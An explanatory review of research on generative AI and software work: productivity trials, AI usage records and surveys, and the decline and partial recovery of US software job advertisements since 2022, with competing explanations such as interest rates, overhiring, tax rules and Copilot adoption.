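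Noy and Zhang had 444 college-educated professionals write press releases and similar documents, and gave ChatGPT to a random subset of them. Those with ChatGPT finished 0.8 standard deviations faster, and evaluators who did not know who had used it rated their work 0.4 standard deviations higher.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave GPT-4 to some of 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On tasks that the model could do well, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work graded 40% higher. On a task outside the model's abilities, they did 19 percentage points worse than the consultants without it. They seem to have trusted confident but wrong answers.

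Newer trials cover a wider range of work. Cruces and colleagues asked 1,174 Argentine adults to solve a business problem, some with a GPT-4.1 assistant. The assistant raised scores by 1.2 standard deviations among people with less education and 0.8 among those with more. Ju and Aral had 2,310 people make advertisements with either another person or an AI system. Those working with AI were about 73% more productive per person at writing the text, but pairs of people made better images. In Kenya, Otis and colleagues gave 640 small business owners a GPT-4 adviser for five months and found no significant average effect on revenue or profit.

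### Do programmers gain more?

Researchers report gains in different units, so the table converts time savings into extra output where possible. Peng and colleagues call their result "55.8% faster", meaning a 55.8% cut in time, which more than doubles the number of tasks someone can finish in an hour. The Google row comes from a trial by Paradis and colleagues, also on Imas's list, in which AI tools cut the time for a task by 21%.

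| Work | Researchers | Participants | Change in output for the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, one small exercise | Peng and colleagues | 95 freelancers | +126% |
| Programming at three companies | Cui and colleagues | 4,867 developers | +26% |
| Programming at Google | Paradis and colleagues | Google staff | +27% |
| Programming on familiar open-source projects, early 2025 | Becker and colleagues | 16 developers | −16% |
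| Programming on open-source projects, from August 2025 | Becker and colleagues | 57 developers | +22% (returning), +4% (new) |
| Customer support | Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond | 5,172 support staff | +14% to +15% |
| Consulting exercises that suited the model | Dell'Acqua and colleagues | 758 consultants | At least +25% |
| Advertising text | Ju and Aral | 2,310 people | +73% |

Copilot's 26% gain at the three companies is higher than the 14% to 15% in customer support, but its interval of 6% to 46% includes the lower figure. Consultants gained about as much as programmers. The studies differ in tools, tasks and measures, so a ten-point gap in either direction means little. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) cites a review by Fruits and Stout in which most measured gains were 15% to 50%, in fields that include programming, writing, consulting and customer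 support.

Peng and colleagues' result looks exceptional partly because of the setting. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined 14 studies of programmers' productivity and found an average gain of 0.33 standard deviations. The gain was 0.73 in laboratory experiments, 0.19 inside companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, and the last two did not differ significantly from zero. The laboratory figure is close to the 0.8 that Noy and Zhang, who also used set tasks, found for writing speed. This comparison is rough because standard deviations depend on how much the participants vary, but it does not suggest that programmers gain more than writers.

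The size of the gain therefore can't by itself explain why software led the hiring. The other reasons must matter more, including the low cost of adopting a coding assistant, the ease of testing code and, above all, the need for people to build AI products.

Most of these trials tested much weaker tools than those of late 2026. Copilot in 2022 completed a few lines or a function at a time, while current agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Gains in programming may now exceed those in other jobs, because agents are more advanced at programming than at most other work. But that would not explain the early lead, because software jobs were already well ahead in generative AI advertisements in 2023 and early 2024, when employers could buy only code completion and chatbots. The old trials are therefore the right evidence for that period.

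### Why the results for programmers differ

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in the tasks. A developer can complete a short, clearly specified exercise without knowing an existing program, but at work has to fit new code into old code and get a colleague to approve it. The 16 developers in METR's first trial knew their projects so well that AI had less to speed up.

Experience with the tool may matter too. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?* notes that the one developer in METR's first trial who had used Cursor for more than 50 hours worked 38% faster with AI. One developer's result isn't enough to establish a pattern, and METR found no clear sign of learning over the first 30 to 50 hours of use.

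Researchers also measure productivity differently. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) found 187 productivity measures across studies of coding assistants, with a typical study using five. Many count activity, such as lines of code or pull requests, which AI can increase without more useful work getting done. A developer with an assistant may write longer code or split one change into three. In METR's first trial, developers wrote 47% more lines per hour of expected work when they could use AI, although they took longer. METR avoided the problem by having developers define each task before the coin flip.

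Studies with weaker designs may exaggerate the gains. Maier and colleagues found an average gain of 0.08 standard deviations in studies with a low risk of bias and 0.50 in the others, although the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.089). They found no upward trend in the gains between 2022 and 2025, even though the models improved. This may not hold in 2026, because few of their studies tested agents.

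### Novices and experts

Novices usually gain more. The less experienced customer support staff resolved 30% to 35% more issues per hour, while the most skilled gained almost nothing and sometimes gave slightly worse answers. Imas suggests that the tool suits this work because it can learn the habits of good staff from past conversations and pass them on. Weaker writers gained most from ChatGPT. At Microsoft, newer and more junior developers gained more from Copilot and were more likely to adopt it. Peng and colleagues also report larger time savings for less experienced programmers, but that result just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.063).

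Less experienced workers don't always gain the most. At Google, more experienced engineers saved more time. In Kenya, businesses that were already doing well improved by about 15% with an AI adviser, while weaker ones did 8% to 10% worse than comparable businesses without it. A support worker can simply send a suggested reply, but a business owner has to judge which advice fits her shop, and the stronger owners presumably already had good judgement. METR's first trial also showed that general expertise differs from knowledge of a particular program.

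Agents may change the pattern again. In the website trial, students with weak programming backgrounds submitted code as accurate as stronger students' code when they used the agent. With the chatbot, the stronger students did better. Background still predicted how well students understood the result with either tool. Before their trial, Bennett and colleagues predicted that, contrary to most earlier findings, people with more coding knowledge and experience would gain more from AI, especially from the stronger models.

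Novices can also lose their gains when they stop using the tool. In the Argentine trial, AI closed about 75% of the gap between people with more and less education, but most of the gap returned when the participants worked without it. Shen and Tamkin gave AI help to some of 52 software engineers who were learning an unfamiliar programming library. Those with help scored 50% on a later quiz, compared with 67% for the others. The engineers with help finished about two minutes faster, a difference that could be due to chance. Among them, those who asked the AI for explanations scored much better than those who had it do the work.

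Junior software vacancies have fallen, even though the trials suggest that novices gain most from AI. Both can be true because the trials measure how much more a junior developer can do with AI, while an employer may compare that developer with a senior one who can hand the same work to an AI agent.

### What the trials leave out

None of these trials measures hiring, because they compare people inside a company whose size and plans stay the same. Microsoft could learn from its trial that developers with Copilot finish more pull requests, but not whether it would then employ fewer developers, take on more projects or cut its prices. Measuring those effects would require giving AI to some companies and withholding it from others for several years. The companies in Cui and colleagues' trials gave everyone access within eight months, and Microsoft ended its trial early because developers in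 the control group were asking for the tool.

Trials of individuals also don't measure what happens when the work moves on to colleagues. Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, matching each new user of an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. Developers who used all three of code completion, agents that work alongside them, and agents that work alone made 180% more code changes, but started or worked on only 50% more projects and released only 30% more software. The researchers estimate that AI output and human effort are strong complements, so the need for people to review and release the code limits how much software gets released.

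These results do not come from trials, and people who adopt a new tool may have been about to do more work anyway. For code completion alone, this method gives about 40% more code changes, while the company trials found a 14% increase, with a standard error of 10 points. The decline in gains from code to finished software is more convincing than any one figure, because the same bias would probably affect every stage.

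Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found a similar bottleneck in records from 718 companies that adopted AI tools at different times. Coding became more productive, but the gains did not fully translate into higher software output or employment. After companies adopted agents, reviews took longer and reviewers sent back a larger share of the code for changes. Employers in that position have reason to want more people who can review code, usually senior developers.

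Maintenance costs appear later still. Developers may have to repair or extend a program for years, but a typical trial ends when the code passes its tests. Balepur and colleagues come closest to measuring these costs with their second task, which came straight after the first. Their students struggled to extend code they had not written, and a company's staff may face the same problem months later, when the person who prompted the agent has left.

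## Who uses generative AI at work: usage records and worker surveys

Researchers use AI companies' usage records and worker surveys to study who chooses to use generative AI, because trials show only how a tool affects the people who receive it. In both the records and the surveys, software workers are among the heaviest users. But other office workers use generative AI far more than job advertisements would suggest.

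Anthropic's researchers reported in early 2025 that computer and mathematical tasks made up 37% of conversations with its chatbot, Claude. OpenAI's researchers reported later that year that programming made up 4.2% of ChatGPT messages. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because the two companies have different products and customers and count different things.

### How Anthropic matches conversations to occupations

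Anthropic publishes its usage records as the Anthropic Economic Index. The method comes from *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), in which Handa, Tamkin and colleagues analysed millions of Claude conversations. An AI model reads each conversation and picks the closest matching task from the O*NET database. Because the list of tasks is so long, the model works down from broad groups to a single task. O*NET also links tasks to occupations, so the researchers can add up the conversations for each occupation.

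Anthropic classifies Claude conversations by task rather than by the user's occupation. If a nurse asks Claude to correct a script that sorts her shift records, the conversation counts as computer work. A student's programming homework can be counted the same way. In February 2026, 12% of conversations on the Claude.ai website were for coursework and 42% were personal.

Managers were 23% of respondents in Anthropic's own survey of Claude users, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. Managers presumably use Claude mostly for writing, analysis or code, which O*NET lists under other occupations.

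The mix of tasks also depends on whose conversations researchers study. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) matched about 789,000 public chatbot conversations to O*NET. It shows less educational work than Anthropic's index and more tasks from protective services, such as policing. Neither dataset represents workers in general, and the public conversations come only from people who agreed to share them.

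### Coding moves out of the chat window

Computer and mathematical tasks stayed near 40% of Claude use through 2025. By February 2026, they made up 35% of conversations on Claude.ai, according to Anthropic's March 2026 report. That was 18% lower than in August 2025, when the share must have been a little above 40%.

Over the same six months, the category's share of traffic rose by 14% on Anthropic's application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to Claude. Much of that traffic now comes from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, so the fall on Claude.ai partly reflects programmers moving from the chat window to an agent. Anthropic expects this move to change their jobs sooner, because people supervise API work less closely.

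API figures aren't comparable with chat figures. A programmer who fixes a bug in one chat adds one conversation to the count, but Claude Code splits the same job into smaller requests, and Anthropic labels each one as a task. Coding's share of API traffic can therefore grow without a matching rise in the software work people do.

The other reason for the fall on Claude.ai is a change in its users. New users in early 2026 asked more about sports results, products and home repairs. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the ten most common tasks fell from 24% of conversations to 19%. Anthropic's January edition had described the top ten tasks as mostly coding.

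In Anthropic's newest edition, from June 2026, computer and mathematical workers made up roughly 30% of survey respondents, which Anthropic describes as comparable to their share of Claude usage. They hold 4% of US jobs. Anthropic also sorted conversations by what Claude produced. Code and technical work made up about a sixth of the output in chat and in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. This share is well below 30% partly because it excludes Claude Code, and partly because a programmer who asks why a program fails may receive an explanation instead of code.

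Anthropic sells coding tools, so it benefits if people see Claude as a tool for skilled, well-paid work, but it has also published figures that weaken that view. The average hourly wage associated with the tasks people bring to Claude.ai fell from $49.30 to $47.90 in the three months to February.

### ChatGPT messages

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. The sample included only consumer accounts, excluding those that companies and universities pay for. An AI model sorted the messages into 24 categories. Practical guidance, information-seeking and writing accounted for nearly 80% of messages.

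By June 2025, 73% of the messages were unrelated to work, so it is fairer to compare only the work messages with Claude's. Technical help, which combines programming, calculations and data analysis, fell from 18% of work messages in July 2024 to just over 10% a year later. Programming alone can't have exceeded that share, but it made up 33% of work-related Claude conversations. Counting only work use narrows the gap, but Claude's programming share is still at least three times as high.

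The rest probably comes from differences in customers and products. Programmers favoured Claude early on, while Chatterji and colleagues cite an estimate that ChatGPT had more than ten times as many visitors as Claude in April 2025. They also suggest that ChatGPT's share of technical help fell because programming moved to the API, code editors and agents such as OpenAI's Codex. Programming moved away from Claude.ai in a similar way.

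OpenAI's records of its business customers support this explanation. In its *Enterprise signals*, which runs to June 2026, writing is the most common use of ChatGPT, but coding and "system or agent operations" together make up nearly 75% of messages to agents. Technical work's share therefore ranges from a small minority to a large majority, depending on the product.

| Source | Product and period | Unit | Category | Share |
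|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude.ai, February 2026 | Conversations | Computer and mathematical tasks | 35% |
| Anthropic | Chat and Cowork, spring 2026 | Conversations | Code and technical output | About 17% |
| Chatterji and colleagues | ChatGPT consumer accounts, 2024 to 2025 | Messages | Programming | 4.2% |
| Chatterji and colleagues | The same accounts, July 2025 | Work messages | All technical help | Just over 10% |
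| OpenAI | Agents at business customers, to June 2026 | Messages | Coding and system or agent operations | Nearly 75% |

Agents' share is even larger when measured by text instead of messages. By June 2026, Codex accounted for 64% of the tokens (short chunks of text) that OpenAI's products generated for business customers. An agent working through a long job generates far more text than a chatbot answering a question, so this share reflects computing work more than the number of people using agents.

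Workers outside programming now use AI agents too. Between February and June 2026, the number of weekly Codex users at business customers grew 108-fold in legal departments and 41-fold in sales, compared with fivefold in engineering. These multiples are a poor guide to the current mix of users, because the non-technical departments started with few. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) adds that engineering or coding made up over a quarter of what OpenAI's own staff in business functions did with Codex, so some coding is done by people who were not hired to code.

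OpenAI has an interest in how both publications portray the use of its products. The consumer study presents ChatGPT as an aid to almost everyone's decisions. The business report ranks customers by tokens generated per user, calls the top tenth "frontier firms" and advises the others to catch up, which would mean using more of OpenAI's products. OpenAI acknowledges, however, that tokens are an imperfect measure of business value.

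OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (August 2026) reports that practical guidance, writing and information-seeking are still the most common uses of individual accounts, while images and other media are growing fastest.

### Microsoft's Copilot conversations

Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, studied 200,000 US conversations with Bing Copilot, Microsoft's free general chatbot, from January to September 2024. The study does not cover GitHub Copilot, a separate coding assistant that many programmers used.

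The researchers, who all worked for Microsoft, matched each conversation to every applicable activity on O*NET's list of 332 broad work activities, such as explaining technical details. They did this separately for what the user wanted and what the chatbot did, since the two often differ. For example, someone who asks for help with a broken printer wants to repair equipment, while the chatbot gives instructions.

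They then calculated a score for each occupation:

a = sum(I_j × c_j × s_j × w_j)

The sum runs over the occupation's work activities j. I is 1 if an activity makes up at least 0.05% of Copilot use and 0 otherwise. The variable c is the share of conversations in which Copilot completed the task, s is the share in which it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity, and w is the activity's importance to the occupation. The score averages the results for users' goals and the chatbot's actions.

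This score hardly depends on how much people use the chatbot, because an activity that passes the threshold counts in full whether it makes up 0.05% of conversations or 5%. Computer and mathematical occupations can therefore score among the highest, along with sales and office support, even if few people write code with Bing Copilot. Software developers also look up information, explain systems and write documents, which the chatbot did well.

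The scores correlate at 0.73 with Eloundou and colleagues' 2023 predictions. Tomlinson and colleagues think those predictions were too low for software developers and proofreaders, among others. However, matching is uncertain for single conversations. Two people who labelled the same conversations agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), and the AI model agreed with people somewhat less (0.40).

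Microsoft sells AI assistants to offices of every kind, so the researchers' conclusion that AI is relevant to most occupations suits its business. The company has published its scores for each occupation, which lets others check the rankings, but it has not published the conversations behind them.

### Observed exposure

Predictions like those of Eloundou and colleagues cover what a language model could speed up. In 2026 Anthropic introduced "observed exposure", which counts only the tasks that people already do with Claude. A task counts if Eloundou and colleagues rated it as feasible and it appears often enough in work-related Claude use. Tasks that Claude automates get full weight, and tasks where it only assists get half. In simplified form, an occupation's score is

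E = sum(h_t × c_t × a_t)

h is the share of working time spent on task t, c is 1 if the task counts and 0 if it doesn't, and a ranges from 0.5 for assistance to 1 for full automation.

Suppose a customer service worker spends half her time answering billing questions, a fifth drafting letters and the rest calming angry callers. If companies use Claude to answer billing questions automatically, that task adds 50 points to the job's score. If people use Claude to help draft letters, that task adds 10 points, half its share of her time. Calming callers adds nothing, so the job scores 60%.

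Computer programmers have the highest score, at 75%. Customer service representatives come next, because companies increasingly run support through the API. Data entry keyers score 67%, and financial analysts are also near the top. Thirty percent of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, have a score of zero.

Computer and mathematical occupations as a whole score 33%, compared with 94% on Eloundou and colleagues' measure. The 33% is an average weighted by employment, so the larger occupations in the group must score well below the 75% for computer programmers. The official classification lists programmers, who mainly write code to someone else's design, separately from the far more numerous software developers, so the 75% doesn't describe most software workers.

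Of the Claude use that Anthropic has matched to tasks, 97% is for tasks that Eloundou and colleagues had rated as feasible. But many feasible tasks don't appear. For example, Eloundou and colleagues rated authorising drug refills as fully exposed, but Anthropic has never observed Claude doing it. Legal limits, missing software and the need to check results may explain such gaps.

Observed exposure is limited because it treats Claude's customers as representative of all workers. Coding is unusually common among them, which probably raises programmers' scores, while tasks that people do mainly with ChatGPT may look unexposed. Anthropic found that when an occupation's score is ten points higher, the official forecast of its job growth to 2034 is 0.6 points lower. This link is weak, and it is with forecast rather than actual growth. Researchers who use observed exposure to study employment should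 check their results against a measure from another source.

### AI-written code on GitHub

None of these records show how much of the resulting code people keep. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) examined finished work instead. They trained a classifier to recognise code written with substantial AI help and applied it to more than 80 million contributions to open-source Python projects on GitHub. They estimate that by December 2024, AI wrote about 30% of the Python functions that US contributors added, compared with about 12% for contributors in China.

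Newer GitHub users relied on AI more than long-time users did. Men and women adopted it at similar rates, although women made up only 12% of the Claude users whom Anthropic surveyed. Both results can be true if few developers are women but male and female developers are about equally likely to use AI.

Academics can study public code without relying on data selected by an AI company. But Python programmers who publish their work aren't typical of those who maintain a bank's systems, and a classifier can miss AI-generated code that a person has rewritten. The data also end before coding agents became common, so the share of code written with AI is probably much higher now.

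Even so, generative AI appeared much more often in new code than in job advertisements. In September 2024, about one in 20 US data analytics advertisements on Indeed mentioned it, and the rate for software was lower. Three months later, AI was writing close to a third of the new Python functions in Daniotti and colleagues' US data.

### What workers report

Surveys can reach people whichever AI product they use. The main academic source is the Real-Time Population Survey, a national online survey of US adults. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, uses it to estimate that nearly 40% of working-age Americans had used generative AI by August 2024, and that more than a quarter of workers had used it for their jobs.

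Generative AI use at work was above 40% in computer, management and business occupations and about 20% among blue-collar workers. Computer workers had the highest rate, with managers close behind, and the highest rate was only about twice the lowest. The gap in job advertisements was much larger that year, when ads for computer jobs listed AI skills more than three times as often as ads for any other occupational group.

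In late 2023, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard invited 100,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to take a survey. About half of respondents had used ChatGPT, from 79% of software developers to 34% of financial advisers. In a later round, 83% of workers used chatbots if their employers encouraged it, and 47% used them without that encouragement. The researchers, who had no AI product to promote, linked the answers to government records of pay and hours.

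In the 2025 annual survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 84% of respondents used AI tools or planned to, and about half of the professional developers used them daily. More respondents distrusted the tools' accuracy (46%) than trusted it (33%). Respondents choose to take part in the survey. Stack Overflow also sells AI companies access to its archive, so it has reasons to show both that developers use AI and that they still need human answers.

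Anthropic's survey, which began in April 2026, links the answers of about 9,700 Claude users to their use of Claude. Respondents thought AI could do a larger share of their work than the observed exposure scores for their occupations suggest. People with at least 15 years' experience estimated a share about ten percentage points lower than those in their first year did. Of all respondents, 86% said AI made them faster. That figure is weak evidence about workers in general, because Anthropic excluded people who rarely used Claude. Respondents may also have misjudged their speed. Programmers in METR's first trial believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

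Surveys can count a worker who asks ChatGPT to improve one email a week as an AI user, the same as a developer who runs agents all day. Bick, Blandin and Deming estimated that AI assisted no more than a few per cent of all US work hours in 2024, although more than a quarter of workers used it.

### Use that advertisements miss

The share of workers who use generative AI is still far larger than the share of job advertisements that mention it. In January 2025, less than 0.3% of US advertisements on Indeed mentioned it, about a hundredth of the share of workers who had used it at work the previous summer. Both shares have since risen. Anthropic (2025) reports that 40% of US employees used AI at work in 2025, twice the share in 2023. That is nearly ten times the share of Indeed advertisements that mentioned AI of any kind at the end of the year.

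Many of these workers were already in their jobs when ChatGPT appeared. Even when hiring, employers have little reason to list a skill in job ads that applicants can learn in an afternoon. The Danish figures suggest that many workers started using chatbots without being asked. Their employers may not know how much they use them, and some may have rules against it.

Workers also use AI for tasks outside their own occupations. In *Work at the Frontier*, Chin and Richmond (2026) analysed over 800,000 work messages from US business users of ChatGPT whose accounts recorded their roles. Generic tasks such as writing emails made up 61.5% of the messages, and tasks from the user's own occupation made up 21.8%. The other 16.8% concerned tasks that O*NET assigns to different occupations. Engineering tasks, such as troubleshooting software, accounted for about a fifth of the job-specific messages from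 finance and customer service staff.

Chin and Richmond, who work for OpenAI, suggest that workers try out new combinations of tasks before companies revise job descriptions. If so, advertisements for accountants might not mention these tasks until years after accountants began doing them, if ever. The study covers only eight groups of workers, and its data can't show whether the changes will last. OpenAI also benefits from the idea that its product widens jobs instead of replacing people.

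The gap between use and advertisements is smaller in software, where nearly half of US advertisements on Indeed mentioned AI by April 2026. Software employers have to name the technology when they want someone to build with it, but an employer who expects a lawyer to summarise documents with a chatbot can leave it out. Advertisements are therefore a better measure of demand for people who build with AI than of how many people use it. Usage records can't show how many people build with AI, because a developer who asks Claude for help with a customer chatbot and one who asks for help with a payroll system both count as doing computer work.

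The missing users also affect studies that compare jobs by whether their advertisements mention generative AI. In Gulati and colleagues' comparison, many people in jobs whose advertisements never mentioned it were probably using ChatGPT by 2024. If AI use changes the skills that employers ask for, the change would appear in both groups, and the difference between them would understate the effect.

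## Software job advertisements since 2022: fall, partial recovery and the shift to senior staff

Employers mention AI more often in software advertisements than in most others, but they publish far fewer software advertisements than they did in early 2022. In mid-2026, Indeed had almost 15% more software advertisements in the United States than in February 2025, but still 27.5% fewer than in February 2020. The fall began before ChatGPT's release, but coding assistants probably deepened it later, mainly by reducing the hiring of junior programmers.

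### The Indeed index

Indeed's daily index of US software development job advertisements is seasonally adjusted and equals 100 on 1 February 2020. Software hiring boomed after the first months of the pandemic and turned down in early 2022. In September 2023, Indeed Hiring Lab (2023) described a slowdown in technology hiring that had lasted about 18 months, which implies that it began around March 2022.

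Records of actual hires point to the same month. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) followed 5,414 large companies, using data drawn mainly from LinkedIn profiles. The companies' monthly hiring of technical staff rose from 2.5% of technical headcount to 3.0% during 2021 and began to fall in March 2022.

Indeed Hiring Lab measures the recovery from late February 2025, when Anthropic launched Claude Code. Over the following 16 months or so, software advertisements rose by almost 15% while advertisements of all kinds fell by 7%. But software started from a much lower level. Its index was 72.5 in mid-2026, so it must have been about 63 in February 2025, when the index for all advertisements was about 107.

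The software index stood at 71 at the end of February 2026, according to FRED's *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States*, so it gained about eight points in the first year of its recovery and only one or two in the next few months.

Indeed Hiring Lab reported that at the end of 2025, tech advertisements mentioning AI were about 45% above their February 2020 level, while tech advertisements overall were 34% below theirs. Tech advertisements that don't mention AI must therefore have fallen by more than 34%. The AI and overall series had moved together until early 2024. Some of the difference is probably relabelling, because an employer who adds "AI" to the description of an existing job moves it into the AI group.

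### Openings and hires in autumn 2026

The recovery seems to have stalled. *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) reports figures from TrueUp, which tracks openings at more than 9,000 technology companies worldwide. Engineering openings grew by 29% in 2024 and 15% in 2025, but by only 2.5% in the year to November 2026, when there were fewer than in March. Growth in Indeed's index also slowed after February.

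US job openings of all kinds reached 7.7 million in October, according to Indianapolis Business Journal's *Job openings reach 7.7M, most in 2-plus years* (2026), so a weak economy does not obviously explain the stall in software advertisements. In 2025 software advertisements were rising while the total fell, and by autumn 2026 the pattern had roughly reversed.

Hires have been weaker than openings throughout. Rachitsky also reports data from Live Data Technologies, which tracks job changes. US companies hired about 113,000 software engineers between May 2025 and April 2026, compared with 239,000 at the 2022 peak. Since January 2024, engineering openings have risen by 44% while engineering hires have fallen by 17%.

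Rachitsky concludes that good engineers are getting harder to find, but the figures have other possible explanations. The openings data cover only technology companies, worldwide, while the hires data cover the United States, so some of the new openings may be in other countries. Others may be ghost jobs, so the rise in openings is weaker evidence of recovery than a rise in hires would be.

### Exposure and vacancies

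Indeed Hiring Lab compared the change in each occupation's job advertisements with its exposure to generative AI. Advertisements tended to fall more in the more exposed occupations from May 2022 to May 2026, but those occupations also tended to recover most from May 2025 to May 2026.

Advertisements for an exposed occupation can fall more than those for a less exposed one over four years and still do better in the last year, because the last year is only part of the longer period. In an invented example, advertisements for the exposed occupation fall from 200 to 100 between 2022 and 2025 and then rise to 115, while those for the less exposed one fall from 120 to 110 and then to 105. Over four years the exposed occupation loses 42.5% and the other loses 12.5%. In the last year the exposed occupation gains 15% and the other loses about 5%.

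Indeed's researchers suggest that AI may be shifting from destroying jobs to creating them, but the reversal doesn't establish this. Occupations whose job advertisements have fallen furthest often recover most when conditions improve, whatever caused the fall. The comparison also has no controls, so anything else that affects office work more than manual work, such as interest rates, could produce the same slope in either period.

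### Interest rates, overhiring and tax

Three explanations for the fall do not involve AI. The first is interest rates, which the Federal Reserve began raising in March 2022. Companies pay developers now for products that will earn money later, so higher rates make software projects less attractive, especially for start-ups that depend on investors.

*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) uses monthly unemployment insurance records to estimate the chance that a worker in each occupation and state was claiming benefits. The chance is normally 20% to 80% lower in occupations highly exposed to AI than in those with little exposure. This gap began to shrink in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release.

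The researchers then put exposure and the Federal Reserve's interest rate into the same model. Without interest rates, the model shows a large worsening for exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release. When the effect of exposure can vary with the interest rate, the extra effect after the release is no longer significant and adds almost nothing to the model's fit.

This is good evidence that the damage did not begin in November 2022, but weaker evidence that interest rates caused it. Rates rose steeply once and then stayed high during the same months in which companies adopted generative AI, so a model has little variation to separate the two effects. Unemployment reflects layoffs as well as weak hiring, so it doesn't measure vacancies.

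The second explanation is overhiring, in which companies that recruited heavily in 2021 needed fewer new staff later. In Raymond and Dillon's data, the companies that would later adopt GitHub Copilot had the steepest hiring surge in 2021 and the steepest slowdown in 2022. They mostly kept the people they had hired. Overhiring is a good explanation for a fall from an unusual peak, but a weaker one for why software advertisements were still more than a quarter below their pre-pandemic level four years later.

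The third is a US tax change. Companies could once deduct the whole cost of research in the year they spent the money. From 2022 they had to spread the deduction over five years (Britton, 2025, *What will be the impact of Section 174 in 2026?*), and the law counted software development as research, as the law firm Morgan Lewis (2025) explains. A start-up that earned $1 million and spent all of it on developers' salaries could deduct only $100,000 in the first year, because the five years run from the middle of the tax year. It would owe $189,000 in tax on the other $900,000, at the 21% corporate rate, even though it made no profit.

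The start-up gets the remaining deductions later, so the rule mainly hurt young companies short of cash. Large companies with steady research spending would mostly catch up after five years. In July 2025 Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research, including software, but not for research abroad, according to PwC's *Section 174A restores optionality to tax treatment of US research activities* (2025).

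The House Ways and Means Committee (2025) credits the new law with bringing technology jobs home. It quotes one executive who planned to add five engineers in California instead of hiring in Canada or Latin America, and a staffing agency that saw demand for US developers rise by 15% to 20% from early July. These are anecdotes chosen by a committee that promoted the law, and the wider pattern gives them limited support. Indeed Hiring Lab found that software's share of all advertisements also rose in most of the other large economies it examined, except Germany and France, and a US tax cut for domestic work can't explain a recovery in other countries.

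The tax rule also can't explain why unemployment risk rose among office support staff in early 2022, because it did not apply to most of their pay. Interest rates and overhiring are better explanations for a slump that reached so many kinds of office work. The tax rule may have made the slump worse in software.

### What timing can settle

ChatGPT could not have caused a fall that began around March 2022, because it was not released until November of that year. An earlier version of Copilot is also an unlikely cause. It became generally available only in June 2022, and Frank and colleagues point out that it could not have affected the other office jobs that weakened at the same time.

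The Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026) reached a similar conclusion by comparing Lightcast job advertisements for occupations with high and low observed exposure, the measure based on how people use Claude. The gap between the two groups opened before 2022, showed no clear further break after ChatGPT's release and stopped growing after 2023. The bank's economists argue that the gap should have kept growing if AI were gradually displacing workers.

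The timing of the fall doesn't rule out a later effect from AI, because the original cause may fade while another grows. If interest rates caused most of the fall in 2022 and AI contributed a little more each year from 2023, the total could look like a single smooth decline followed by a plateau.

ChatGPT's release date is also a poor marker of when companies started using AI. GitHub launched Copilot for large companies in January 2023, and 62% of the companies Raymond and Dillon studied had adopted it by mid-2025. Hiring can also change before companies have the tools, because managers who expect AI to write more of the code next year may leave junior jobs unfilled this year.

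The cause of the recovery is also uncertain. Indeed Hiring Lab says people cannot ignore that it coincided with Claude Code, but acknowledges that this doesn't establish a cause. Anthropic did not launch an enterprise version until August 2025, a month after the tax change and almost a year after the Federal Reserve began cutting interest rates. All three could have raised demand for developers within a few months of each other.

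### Companies that adopted Copilot

Researchers can learn more by comparing companies that adopted AI at different times for reasons unrelated to their hiring, as Raymond and Dillon did for GitHub Copilot. Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

Comparing adopters directly with other companies would mislead, because adopters were larger and had grown faster. The researchers instead used the dates on which companies were due to review their existing GitHub contracts. A large company's legal, security and purchasing teams have to approve new software, which is easier during a review than in a separate process. The companies had fixed these dates before Copilot's enterprise launch, so the dates can serve as an instrumental variable, the method Schubert used to study remote work.

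A year after a review, companies were 19.3 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than those still waiting for theirs. They also hired 7.6% fewer technical staff a month. Only some companies adopted because of the review, so the researchers divided the difference in hiring by the difference in adoption. In logarithms, this is

−0.079 / 0.193 ≈ −0.41

which means a fall of about 34% at those companies. The quarterly version of the calculation gives 29%. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 61% to a rise of about 9%, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

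Several checks support the direction of the result. Reviews before Copilot's launch had no effect on technical hiring. Reviews after it had no effect on the hiring of accountants, which makes a general hiring freeze an unlikely explanation. Companies published 14% fewer technical advertisements but kept each one open for about as long, so they seem to have wanted fewer people rather than struggled to find them. Departures didn't rise detectably, and technical headcount hardly changed in the first year.

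The fall was concentrated in junior jobs that consist largely of writing code. The researchers used a language model to estimate from job descriptions how much of the work was coding, and the estimates ranged from 47% for software engineers to 5% for design engineers. Among companies that adopted because of a review, hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40%. There was no detectable fall in hiring of experienced software engineers or in junior hiring for jobs with less coding.

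Companies became more selective when hiring experienced software engineers. These new hires had about 1.3 more years since their first degree and were 4.7 percentage points more likely to have a graduate degree. The companies cut their hiring of junior software engineers and kept hiring experienced ones, even though novices gained most in many productivity trials.

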